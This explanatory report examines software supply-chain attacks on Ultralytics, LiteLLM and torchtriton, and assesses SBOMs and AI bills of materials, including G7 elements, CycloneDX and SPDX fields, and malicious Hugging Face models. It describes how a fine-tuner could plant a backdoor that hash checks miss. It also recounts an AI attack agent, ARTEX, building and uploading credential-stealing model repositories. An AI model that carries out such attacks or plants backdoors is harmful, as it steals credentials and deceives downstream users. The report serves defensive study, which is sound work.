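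In December 2024, attackers put malicious code into releases of Ultralytics, a library that runs the YOLO family of models, which recognise objects in images. They exploited a previously reported weakness in the automated scripts that built the project on GitHub, the site that hosts its source code, according to a summary reproduced by Beyond Identity. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces the first malicious releases to the build cache, which holds files reused to speed up builds. The code therefore entered during the build, much as it had at SolarWinds. For a second round of releases, the attackers used an old upload token, in effect a password, that nobody had revoked.

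The affected Ultralytics versions (8.3.41, 8.3.42, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46) installed a program that uses the victim's computer to generate cryptocurrency. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) dates the attack to 4–7 December and reports that the packages were available for over 12 hours. PyPI gives no download count for these versions. Beyond Identity repeats a figure of almost 60 million, but that is the library's total downloads, not the number of victims. TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack* reports that a developer warned about version 8.3.41 in a GitHub discussion on 5 December.

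LiteLLM, which was attacked in March 2026, lets an application use models from many providers through a single interface. Its build system ran Trivy, a security scanner that is also one of the most widely used tools for making SBOMs. A group called TeamPCP had already compromised Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, identify three mistakes of their own in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). They had not pinned Trivy to a known version, all the build steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The attackers used the stolen PyPI credentials to upload two versions of LiteLLM directly, without changing the public source code.

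Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and its malicious code ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52. It included a file that Python runs every time it starts, so installing the package was enough to trigger the malicious code, as FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* explains. Both versions looked for cloud credentials, login keys and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers.

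An engineer at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools, discovered the attack because the malware had a bug. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how each new Python process ran the malicious file, which started another process, until the engineer's machine crashed. According to FutureSearch's log of the investigation, *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack*, the package reached the machine at 10:58 and the public warning followed at 12:02, 64 minutes later. The AI system the engineer used to investigate at first mistakenly identified its own activity as the cause. Without the bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

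Accounts differ on how long the malicious packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes, FutureSearch says 46, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is the most credible because the engineer downloaded a fresh malicious copy at 11:58, well after the shorter periods had ended. PyPI's first report should also have arrived at 11:58, 1 hour and 19 minutes after the first upload at 10:39. Counting from that upload, PyPI's figure puts the quarantine at about 13:11.

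The longer period also explains why the two download figures differ. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in the first 46 minutes, while PyPI counted over 119,000 in total. One automated build system can download a package many times in a morning, so neither figure shows how many organisations were infected.

### Applying the four questions

| Question | torchtriton | Ultralytics | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
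| Did a duty to provide an SBOM bind anyone? | Only suppliers whose contracts asked for one | The same | The same |
| Would an SBOM have listed the package? | Probably, but few finished products contain a nightly build | Yes | Yes, if the tool followed indirect dependencies |
| Would the entry have differed from a clean one? | Not by name | By version | By version |
| When could users compare it with a warning? | From 30 or 31 December | From 5 December, for the first version | From 12:02 UTC on 24 March |
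| Best likely outcome from an SBOM | Located, with difficulty | Located | Located |

The new version numbers in the Ultralytics and LiteLLM entries would not have exposed anything by themselves, because a change like LiteLLM's from 1.82.6 to 1.82.8 looks like an ordinary update. A very suspicious reader might have noticed that LiteLLM's public source repository had no release numbered 1.82.8, but the mandated inventory does not record whether a matching release exists.

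Checking hashes would not have exposed the LiteLLM attack either, because the attackers had built an internally consistent package. Python packages include a manifest of their own files, and FutureSearch found that the one in version 1.82.8 listed the malicious file with a hash.

The first malicious Ultralytics releases had valid provenance records because they came from the project's real build system, but the second round had none. PyPI regards the missing records as a signal that installers could start checking for, though that check would have caught only the second round.

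torchtriton is the awkward case for a search by name. The genuine and malicious packages had the same one, and the field that might have separated them, the supplier, is the one that *Mind the Gap* found SBOM tools leaving empty. PyTorch published a hash, but of the malicious program inside the package. An SBOM normally records a hash for the package as a whole, if it records one, so a search for PyTorch's value would have found nothing. PyTorch instead gave users a command that looked for the file on each machine. A company still had to know which machines to run it on.

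Stopping these attacks did not require an SBOM. A lockfile with hashes acts as an inventory that the installer enforces by rejecting any other version or altered file. PyPI recommends such files and warns that a plain list of names and versions is not enough. It estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and fetched the newest version. Users of LiteLLM's official container image, which had pinned its dependencies, were not affected.

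PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore recently published packages. A three-day cooldown would have covered all of the LiteLLM exposure but only part of torchtriton's. Cooldowns can also delay urgent fixes unless a team makes exceptions for them.

### Searching by name and version

Supporters of SBOMs can reasonably claim that inventories help most with compromised packages. Once FutureSearch had identified the two bad versions of LiteLLM, a defender needed only the package's name and the two version numbers. Name and version are the simplest fields in the 2021 minimum, and the AI inventory would add nothing useful to them. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) provides the warning in machine-readable form under the package's name, so a program can automatically compare it with thousands of SBOMs.

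The case is strongest for indirect dependencies. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them would have accepted one of the malicious versions. Someone who installed one of these packages might never have heard of LiteLLM, and so would have had no reason to heed the warning. One command shows whether LiteLLM is installed on a single computer, but a company with several hundred applications can hardly rely on each team to remember what it installed.

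Automation matters even more when attackers compromise many packages at once. According to a security notice from LiteLLM, on 11 May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of over 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including version 2.4.6 of the package for using Mistral AI's models. Checking that many names by hand would be tedious, but a machine can do it in seconds.

Ultralytics users needed the exact version numbers. The affected versions skip 8.3.43 and 8.3.44, so a search for "8.3.41 or later" would have flagged releases that PyPI does not list as malicious. A search on 5 December for the one version named in the first warning would have missed the malicious releases that followed, so a company would have had to search again as the warnings changed, much as with Log4j.

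### One infection, hour by hour

Suppose two companies that sell chat assistants both use LiteLLM. The first makes an SBOM for every build and keeps them all in a searchable database. The second has no SBOMs. On 24 March, a build server at each company installs version 1.82.8.

The table combines the real events of that day with invented ones. The times marked "assumed" include the ten minutes the first company needs for its search, the 48 hours the second needs to ask its teams and check by hand, and the four hours each needs to replace the stolen keys.

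| Time (UTC) | Company with a current inventory | Company without one |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March, 10:52 | Attackers upload version 1.82.8 | The same |
| 11:10 (assumed) | Build server installs it | The same |
| 11:20 (assumed) | Attackers have the server's keys | The same |
| 12:02 | FutureSearch publishes its warning | The same |
| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines the package | The same |
| 14:00 (assumed) | Security team reads the warning | The same |
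| 14:10 (assumed) | Team finds the affected server | Search continues |
| 18:10 (assumed) | Team has replaced the keys | Search continues |
| 26 March, 14:00 (assumed) | No further search needed | Team finds the affected server |
| 26 March, 18:00 (assumed) | No further search needed | Team has replaced the keys |

On these assumptions, the attackers hold working keys for 6 hours and 50 minutes at the first company and for 54 hours and 40 minutes at the second. The inventory saves nearly two days, a substantial benefit that comes entirely from the assumed difference in search times. If the second company could finish its search in eight hours, the advantage would shrink to 7 hours and 50 minutes. The second company could also skip the search and replace the keys on every build server at once. If that took 24 hours (another assumption), it would finish at 14:00 on 25 March, less than 20 hours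 behind the first company.

The inventory does not prevent the theft at either company, because even a team that searched at 12:02, when the warning came out, would have been 42 minutes too late.

How much two days matter depends on how fast the attackers work. The SANS Internet Storm Center reports that TeamPCP used an automated tool to check which stolen credentials still worked, and it cites a disclosure by the company Mercor as an example of the harm delay can cause. However, Trend Micro found that a ransomware group began publishing victims on 15 April, three weeks after the LiteLLM attack, with data attributed to the stolen credentials. Replacing the keys on 24 March would not have stopped an intruder who logged in that afternoon, but it would have blocked anyone who tried to use them later.

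### Installations that no SBOM recorded

The first company in the example made and kept an SBOM for every build, which is unusual. Many SBOMs describe a product at the time of its release. If the company had made SBOMs only for releases, and its last release had been on 20 March, its newest SBOM would have listed an earlier version of LiteLLM. A search would then have wrongly suggested that the company was unaffected, which could have led it to stop looking while the second company continued.

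A later SBOM would not have corrected the mistake. Dholakia and Jaff write that PyPI had deleted the malicious packages by 16:00 on 24 March. The next build without a pinned version would have fetched an older, safe one, and its SBOM would have listed that one. If the company kept only its latest SBOM, the evidence would have disappeared within a day. The Hacker News (2026) confirmed in August that PyPI's release history no longer lists either malicious version.

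Developers' own computers are a bigger gap, because a product's SBOM does not cover the tools on a laptop. FutureSearch's project was pinned to versions of LiteLLM below 1.77.3 and used 1.70.4. According to the company's reconstruction from editor logs, the malicious version arrived through a plug-in for an engineer's code editor six minutes after the attackers uploaded it. An SBOM of the project would have correctly listed version 1.70.4, but the laptop's keys would still have been at risk.

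Build servers pose a similar problem because they may install a package just to run a test and then discard it, so the package never reaches the product or its SBOM. They also tend to hold the passwords that attackers want most. In Shai-Hulud 2, another campaign against software packages, 59% of the 6,943 compromised machines were build servers, according to a summary of GitGuardian's research in Passwork's *The state of secrets sprawl in 2026* (2026).

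LiteLLM published two scripts, written by an outside contributor, that search the logs of automated build jobs for the malicious version numbers. A log is often better than an SBOM for finding these installs because it records what a machine installed and when, even if nothing was released afterwards. But the scripts can also miss installs. By default they cover only jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44 UTC, which on PyPI's figures leaves out about the last 27 minutes before the quarantine. They also treat a job whose log is no longer available as having no match. A careful team would have widened the window and listed the jobs with missing logs separately.

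### Credentials stolen before the search

Many victims needed to look for signs of compromise from before 24 March, when the first malicious version of LiteLLM appeared. The attackers had published a malicious release of Trivy at 18:05 UTC on 19 March, more than 112 hours earlier. Vectra AI's *The credentials were rotated. They still worked* argues that most of the exposure predates the LiteLLM releases, and that organisations should examine 25 days rather than 40 minutes. A company could therefore search for both malicious versions of LiteLLM, correctly find neither, and still have lost its passwords through Trivy.

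The company's product SBOMs would probably not have mentioned Trivy, since a scanner that inspects a product is not one of the product's components. If the company had used Trivy to make the SBOMs, though, their metadata might list the tool's name and version. CISA's 2026 minimum elements require that information, but they came out four months after the attack.

A search for LiteLLM alone could miss much of the theft. In a dataset from the security company CloudSEK, StepSecurity counted 2,186 organisations and 78,330 distinct secrets exposed between 19 and 24 March. Most of the organisations did not know they were affected until researchers published the list. In eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, researchers at Hudson Rock describe an archive of stolen material that includes 118,829 sets of data from build servers, tied to 2,488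 business domains. Vectra AI's dates suggest that Trivy accounts for much of this, although the headline attributes it all to LiteLLM.

Even a successful search identifies only the machine. An SBOM does not list the passwords and keys that the machine could reach, so the team must find them through other records before replacing them, and it can easily miss one. Trivy's maker, Aqua, revoked the credentials it knew to be compromised on 1 March, but at least one remained usable, according to Vectra AI, and the malicious release came 18 days later.

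Some organisations revoke only some of their exposed credentials, or none. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) found that 64% of the working credentials it had found exposed in 2022 still worked four years later. Those credentials had leaked into public code repositories, perhaps often without their owners' knowledge, so a company that has just suffered an attack should be more likely to revoke its own. The FBI still warned, in an advisory of 2 July 2026 reported by The Hacker News, that criminals were likely to go on using the credentials TeamPCP stole long after the original compromise.

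## Inventories designed for AI, and how complete they are

Companies could search for LiteLLM with an ordinary SBOM, but to search for a compromised model or a poisoned dataset, they would need an SBOM with entries for models and datasets. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a list of what those entries should contain. The two main SBOM formats already had fields for most of it. But inventories of public models contain little about how the models were trained, and most of their information comes from whoever uploaded the model.

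### The G7 elements

The group first outlined the idea in June 2025 in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), available from Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI. Experts from the member countries worked on the details until February 2026. Their list supplements the general 2026 minimum elements, which also apply to AI software, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) confirms.

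The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group sorts fifty elements into seven clusters. The largest, with thirteen elements, covers models. The dataset cluster has ten, as does the cluster for metadata about the inventory itself, such as its author, date and signature. Nine elements describe the AI system as a whole, including how data flows between its parts. The remaining clusters cover security measures (four elements), infrastructure (two) and performance indicators (two).

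In the models cluster, the name, identifier, version, timestamp and licence fields are much the same as for a software package. The producer field can hold several names, because one company may have trained the base model and another fine-tuned it. Two more fields give a hash and the algorithm that produced it. The group defines the hash as that of an "executable component artifact", the phrase that causes problems in CISA's general guidance. But the group gives the weights as an example, so suppliers have less excuse for leaving them out. Anyone compiling an inventory without access to the file should mark the hash as unknown.

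The other five fields describe the model. They cover its architecture and size, its inputs and outputs (such as text or images), its training properties, links to papers and other documents, and a general description. The training properties field lists the techniques used, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but not the training data. It may simply link to a model card, the page on which a publisher describes a model.

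Lineage, meaning the models from which a given model derives, has no field of its own. The group puts it in the general description, along with the model's capabilities and known limitations. The group mentions the predecessor model only as an example of what to write there and says its examples are illustrative, so an author could describe lineage without naming the base model. If the author does name it there, a search program would have to find the name in a paragraph of prose. The metadata cluster has a dependency field that can record when one software component derives from another, and a careful author could use it for models too.

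The datasets cluster begins with a name, an identifier such as a web address, and a licence. The description gives the dataset's purpose, for instance fine-tuning, and the content field gives its subject and format. Further fields cover statistical properties and sensitivity, such as whether the data includes personal information. Three fields matter most for poisoning:

- The hash identifies the exact dataset file.
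- Provenance covers who contributed to the dataset, and how they collected, processed and labelled the data.
- The dependency relationship lists the software used to make the dataset and any other dataset from which it largely derives.

The dependency relationship could help trace planted text from a large collection into a smaller one extracted from it. However, the cluster has no field for a dataset's version or date. If the owner of a dataset on a public hub adds new files under the same name, only the hash will distinguish the old version from the new one. The cluster also has no field for the hash algorithm, so a recipient may have to guess which algorithm to use.

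The elements are "not mandatory", in the group's words, and create no requirements or standards. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, nevertheless calls them "minimum requirements" in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), its page for the document. ANSSI also writes that an AI inventory, combined with the right tools, "effectively ensures the cybersecurity of an AI system". The G7 text, by contrast, warns that an inventory alone is not sufficient to improve security, and that organisations need to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

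### Models and datasets in CycloneDX and SPDX

Most SBOM tools write their output in the CycloneDX or SPDX format. According to Zhang and colleagues, CycloneDX added fields for models and datasets in June 2023, and SPDX followed with version 3.0.

In CycloneDX, a model is a component of the type "machine-learning-model". OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* recommends identifying it by a package URL, a standard address made up of the hub, the owner, the model's name and a commit identifier. This is far more precise than a name because the commit identifier is a code for one saved version of the model's files, and it changes if the owner uploads new weights. A "pedigree" section lists the model's ancestors, and datasets can have their own entries.

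CycloneDX can record more than the G7 group asks for. An author can list every file in the model's folder, including the configuration file and any Python code, and declare the list complete. The format also has a place for prompt templates, so an inventory of the hypothetical chat assistant could include its chat template, which would otherwise have no entry.

The official examples are less thorough. In one, the guide lists Meta's original Llama model as the ancestor of a modified version but gives no commit identifier for Meta's model. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* describes an invented text-to-speech model with a base model and a training dataset. The example gives the dataset's version as "SNAPSHOT" and includes no file hash for the dataset or either model. A developer who copied it would produce a valid inventory that could not reveal a replaced file.

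SPDX began as a way to record software licences, and its AI fields still reflect that. SPDX's *AI* and *Dataset* require exactly one concluded licence for every AI package and every dataset, meaning the licence the inventory's author believes applies. Hashes are optional. In a draft of the SPDX model from the standards body OMG, an entry can have any number of integrity values, including none. Information about training is also optional, and in nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* it is a plain text string. In February, Bennet (2026) presented a release candidate for the next version in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, which updates the AI and dataset fields.

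### What a recipient can check

A recipient can test some of these fields against the files, but has to take others on trust.

| Field | How a recipient could check it | What a successful check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | Recompute it from the downloaded file | Whether the file was harmful from the start |
| Architecture and size | Read the configuration file and count the weights | How the model behaves |
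| Identifier, version, licence | Compare them with the model's page on the hub | Whether that page is accurate |
| Producer | Check the account or a digital signature | Whether the account holder is honest |
| Lineage | Compare the weights with those of the named base model, if they are public | Whether there are other, undeclared ancestors |
| Dataset hash | Recompute it, if the dataset is public | Whether the producer trained the model on that dataset |
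| Dataset provenance, training properties | No direct check without the producer's own records | Almost everything |

The dataset hash is the easiest of these to misread. Suppose the stranger who fine-tuned the customer-service model lists a clean public dataset in the inventory with its correct hash. The company downloads the dataset, recomputes the hash and gets a match. But the stranger also trained the model on 200 conversations written to plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The inventory passes every check the company can make, because the hash identifies a dataset but doesn't show what the model was trained on.

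Free-text fields are even weaker evidence. A statement such as "we filtered the data for harmful content" may be true and may help an engineer choose between two models, but it proves nothing about either. Some newer tools try to address this problem by generating and signing the inventory during training, so that it records the files the training program actually read.

### A measurement of 97,940 inventories

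Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, examined how much of this information exists for public models. They collected 2,942,466 model records from Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, about 3.3% of the total. They then generated an inventory for each model in the CycloneDX format, using a free tool from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security.

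The tool also scores each inventory out of 100. It looks for fields in five categories, and for each category it multiplies the share of those fields that are present by the category's weight. It adds up the five results, then lowers the total by 10% if two or three fields it treats as critical are missing, or by 20% if four or more are. If five or more fields from a less serious group are missing, it lowers the score by 5%, on top of any other reduction.

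The average score was 54.31. The averages for each category show where the points came from:

| Category | Weight | Average coverage | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.00 |
| Basic information about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |

These points add up to 57.0, so the reductions took another 2.7 points off the average score. Scores varied little, with half between 50.9 and 58.1 and the highest at 68.7.

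The full marks for required fields were easy to earn, because the tool can fill in all four fields without any information about the model. They are the name of the format, the version of its specification, the inventory's serial number and the inventory's own version number, all of which describe the document. The average inventory earned only 37 of the other 80 points, even before the reductions.

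File hashes did not contribute to any of the scores and are not in the study's list of counted fields. Scores for basic information ranged from 71.5% to 85.5%, which correspond to five and six fields out of seven, but the study lists only six. The tool therefore seems to have checked for a seventh field that no inventory contained. If that field was a hash, all 97,940 inventories lacked one, and if it was something else, hashes were not part of the score. Every inventory included a version, which would identify the files fairly well if it was a commit identifier, but the score depends only on whether the field is filled.

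The inventories contained few details about training. They listed at least one dataset for 38,542 models (39.35%) and hyperparameters (the settings chosen for training) for about a quarter. They listed technical limitations for 16.74% and a safety-risk assessment for 9.76%. Almost every inventory had a description, but only 211 descriptions (0.22%) contained more than placeholder text.

The tool may have caused some of the gaps. Seven model-card fields, including intended use and information about training, were empty in every inventory. It is hard to believe that not one publisher among almost 98,000 had stated what a model was for, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that limits in the tool's extraction may have affected the results. The study therefore measures what an automatic inventory would contain, and a person reading the model cards would probably find more. But the sample leaves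 out the least-downloaded models, whose documentation may well be worse, and it would also miss a newly uploaded malicious model.

### Completeness and accuracy

According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's page *OWASP AIBOM Generator*, the tool analyses the information available on Hugging Face and organises it into a consistent structure. The uploader supplies most of that information, and the tool has no independent source on how the model was made. If the uploader names the wrong dataset, the tool copies that name into the inventory and gives it the same number of points as the correct one.

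An attacker who writes a detailed but false model card will therefore score higher than an honest student who leaves most of it blank. The attacker can also copy the card from a well-known model and upload it with altered weights. Many of the 269 inventories with the top score were for converted or republished versions of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. There is no reason to think these versions were malicious, but their scores show that a third party's copy can be as well documented as any original.

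A low score is more informative than a high one because it shows a buyer what to ask the publisher. A publisher who cannot name the training data when asked is probably a poor choice for a sensitive system.

### Incidents, contracts and the EU AI Act

An AI inventory can help a company find affected systems after someone discovers a compromised model or a tainted dataset, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's analysis. This is the best argument for AI inventories, and it also held up for compromised packages. The benefit is realistic for models because the search needs only a name and a commit identifier, and a tool can collect both automatically.

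Searching the inventories is much less reliable for datasets. If researchers announced that a popular dataset contained planted text, a search of the 97,940 inventories could find only models whose publishers had declared that dataset. The inventories for 59,398 models have no dataset entry.

Inventories can also give buyers some leverage. Friedman and Leiserson (2026) make the fullest case for this in *Driving AI Transparency*. Friedman led work on SBOMs at NTIA and CISA, so he is experienced but also an advocate. He and Leiserson argue that a buyer can easily tell whether a supplier has delivered a well-formed inventory, and that a component missing from it could count as a breach of contract. Their draft clause would require a contractor to keep records of an AI system's software, models and datasets that are detailed enough to assess newly discovered risks promptly.

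If such a clause made the company that sells the chat assistant answer an agency's questions about the model's origin, the company would have a good reason to pick a model whose publisher could answer them. Unlike a pseudonymous uploader, a supplier under contract also takes a legal risk if it gives false answers.

Friedman and Leiserson do not think governments should simply write the G7 list into contracts. They say a list of voluntary elements can hardly serve as a baseline, and some of its fields, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. If buyers demanded inventories before agreeing on the contents, suppliers would have to produce a different version for each customer. Friedman and Leiserson would start with a shorter list of 21 fields for a working group to consider, together with a full SBOM. The 21 fields include the dataset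 version, which the G7 list lacks. Their model legislation would give an official 540 days to settle the minimum elements and another 180 to update the purchasing rules, so a binding requirement would be about two years away.

In Europe, inventories could help with documentation that the law will require anyway. Annex IV of the EU AI Act covers a system's architecture, training methods, training datasets and the origin of its data. Morgan Lewis notes that the relevant duties fall on providers of "high-risk" systems, and in June 2026 it described them as not yet in effect. The act does not require an AI inventory, but Annex IV clearly overlaps with the G7 fields, so a company that already kept a good inventory could reuse much of it. That would save work, but it gives little reason to expect that the documents would expose an attack.

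### Secrets, false statements and missing warnings

Many large AI companies treat their training data and model lineage as trade secrets, so the fields most relevant to poisoning will often be empty for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson reply that the inventory should record each gap as a "known unknown", and that pressure from buyers could make suppliers more open over time. An explicit gap is better than a missing field because buyers can compare suppliers by what they withhold, but that comparison won't help them choose if every leading supplier withholds the same information.

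One compromise would be to let officials see information that is withheld from the public. The US Department of Commerce originally proposed that importers and makers of internet-connected vehicles submit an SBOM or a hardware equivalent every year. After companies objected that the information was sensitive, the department instead required them to certify that they had investigated their supply chains and to provide supporting records on request. A similar rule for AI would protect trade secrets and let investigators examine training records after an incident, but it would do little for customers who need to find out quickly whether their chatbot was affected.

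False or mistaken claims are a harder problem. Friedman and Leiserson concede that the original sources of a dataset may be difficult to verify and unavailable to later users. They suggest certificates from outside assessors, and they rely on contract law and penalties for false claims. These measures would deter a supplier from lying about its data, but they would not help if the supplier did not know that somebody had planted text in a dataset it had honestly named.

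Even an accurate inventory needs a list of known malicious components to check against, such as the public lists of malicious Python package versions. The OWASP CycloneDX guide says that AI inventories can likewise help identify malicious models before anyone builds them into an application, but a search can find only models that someone has already listed as malicious. There are few examples to list. Red Hat Research's *AI BOM for Compliance and Security*, a project that develops tests for tampered models, describes real tainted models as "rarely available" and tests its methods partly through simulated attacks. Such attacks may be rare, or people may seldom notice them.

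Supporters can fairly answer that warnings and inventories have to develop together, since nobody will maintain a database of bad models if customers have no inventories to check against it. Linking the two poses little technical difficulty, because a model on Hugging Face can have a package URL, and a warning could use the same one. Copies are harder to trace. People routinely convert popular models to other formats or compress them to run on smaller machines, which produces files with new hashes and usually new names. Customers could match a warning about the original to these copies only if the uploaders had recorded where they came from.

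## Malicious model files on Hugging Face

Ordinary malware disguised as a model is not hard to find on Hugging Face, though models with tampered weights may be rare. In the best-documented cases, the attackers put their code in a file that runs when someone loads or sets up the model, and either left the weights unchanged or included none. Because such a model is already malicious when it is uploaded, an AI inventory can record it accurately, including its hash, and still show no sign of a problem.

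### How loading a model runs code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risky instructions into three groups. Import instructions fetch a function or class, invocation instructions call it, and alteration instructions change an existing object. Harmless model files need these instructions too. For example, to rebuild a block of weights, a file may import a PyTorch function and call it with the saved numbers. But the format does not limit which functions a file can import, so an attacker can include one that runs operating-system commands. ReversingLabs, a security company, points out that Python executes each instruction as it reads it. If loading fails halfway with an error, any harmful code near the start of the file has already run.

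A safetensors file has no such instructions. The loading software reads the name, shape and position of each block of weights and copies the numbers into memory. The format prevents the code execution that pickle allows, but it doesn't protect against weights that someone has edited to produce false answers, as researchers did with a model called PoisonGPT.

Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories (version-controlled model folders) created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had over 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. According to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), 95.7% of safetensors adoptions came from an automatic conversion tool, and 98.7% of repositories kept their old PyTorch files after the conversion. An inventory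 could therefore correctly list a model's format as safetensors even though the same repository held a pickle file that another program might load.

An uploader can also supply code outside the weights file. If Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, does not support a model's design, the uploader can add Python files to the repository and point to them in config.json. If the user has enabled the trust_remote_code option, Transformers downloads and runs those files while loading the model. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains that this code has the same privileges as any other Python program on the machine. The study found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Much of this code has a legitimate purpose, and the study gives DeepSeek-R1 as an example of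 a model that includes it.

SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model load* (2026) describes a flaw that let a malicious configuration file run code even when the user had refused custom code. Pluto Security disclosed the flaw on 4 June 2026. A company could use an ordinary SBOM to search for the vulnerable versions of the Transformers library, just as it would for Log4j, but the search would not find the malicious models that exploited the flaw.

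### Two test files, an AI agent and a false OpenAI release

ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face whose pickle files opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can send commands to the victim's machine. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked either model as unsafe. ReversingLabs reported them on 20 January 2025, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours. ReversingLabs gives no download figures, but the damage was probably slight, because PyTorch's standard loading function could not open the files and neither model imitated a well-known one. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of a new technique than an attempt to reach many people.

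The fake Llama model of 24 November 2026 was also partly a test, but one run by an AI agent. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the report that JFrog, another security company, published that day. The agent was ARTEX, a system for carrying out cyberattacks that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and nobody has identified the person directing it. ARTEX uploaded a model named "llama-3.2-1b-tuned" that contained a credential-stealing program instead of weights. The configuration file pointed to malicious Python code, two pickle files carried the same code, and the chat template contained another attempt to run commands.

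Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine. The program worked and posted the agent's own API key and database password to Hugging Face. The account then uploaded nine malformed test repositories. About five hours after the first test, it published "mistral-7b-utterance" under a new account name. This repository had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no data stolen from real victims.

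A much more serious attempt came in May 2026. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated Privacy Filter, a real OpenAI model. The uploader copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word but added an instruction to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers needed neither a pickle file nor trust_remote_code, because the user ran the script by hand.

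HiddenLayer, an AI security company, identified the fake on 7 May. By the time Hugging Face disabled the repository, it had reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers those numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the model, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The download count therefore gives almost no idea of how many people ran the script. HiddenLayer also found six repositories with a nearly identical script under another account. They were uploaded on 24 April, so the operation had been going for at least 13 days.

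### An accurate entry for a malicious model

Purchasing rules did not apply to these uploaders, just as they did not apply to the stranger in the chat-assistant example. They also did not cover a student or engineer who tried the fake Privacy Filter on a laptop. Such people were probably the main targets of a program that steals browser passwords and cryptocurrency.

The mandated inventory would usually have left the model out. CISA's 2026 text should in principle cover malicious scripts better than it covers weights, because it lets suppliers omit files that are not code, and a malicious Python script is code. But the company's SBOM tool would have to detect a script that is downloaded with a model while the program is running. An AI inventory would at least list the model, but it might not list the script, and the fake Mistral had no weights to hash.

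Suppose the company with the chat assistant had wanted to remove personal details from customers' messages and had picked the fake Privacy Filter. Its AI inventory would have listed the producer as "Open-OSS", a name the attacker chose because it looked plausible, and the model as "privacy-filter", followed by OpenAI's description of the real model. The hash would have matched, because the upload was malicious from the start.

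The entry looks normal to anyone who doesn't know that OpenAI publishes under a different account. An employee who knew this could have spotted the difference, and the company might have automated the check by requiring a publisher's signature.

The script fetched its commands from a public web page each time it ran, so the attackers could switch to different malware without changing any file in the repository. Even a complete inventory of the folder would have listed the same hashes before and after the switch.

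Timing is also a problem because developers often try several models before choosing one. A rejected model never gets an entry in the inventory, even if it stole passwords during the trial, just as packages that a build server installed for a test and then discarded went unlisted. An inventory can prevent such a theft only if someone compiles it from the model's page before downloading anything and compares it with the company's rules.

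### Clues in the entry

A company that checked models in advance could look for several warning signs. The table applies them to the five malicious models: the two that ReversingLabs reported, the fake Llama, the fake Mistral and the fake Privacy Filter.

| Clue | Malicious models it would have flagged | Honest models it would also flag |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | ReversingLabs' two, the fake Llama | Those in up to 9.3% of popular recent repositories |
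| Custom code that runs on loading | The fake Llama, the fake Mistral | Those in up to 1.74% of all repositories |
| Publisher not on the company's approved list | All five | Most of the hub |
| Hash on a published list of malicious files | Any whose listed file the inventory covers, but only after discovery | Practically none |

The approved list of publishers is the strictest of these rules and the only one that would have stopped all five. It would also have ruled out the stranger's customer-service model in the chat assistant, even though that model may have been perfectly good. That trade-off is probably reasonable for a bank or a hospital, but a research group that tests dozens of new models a month would find it much harder to accept.

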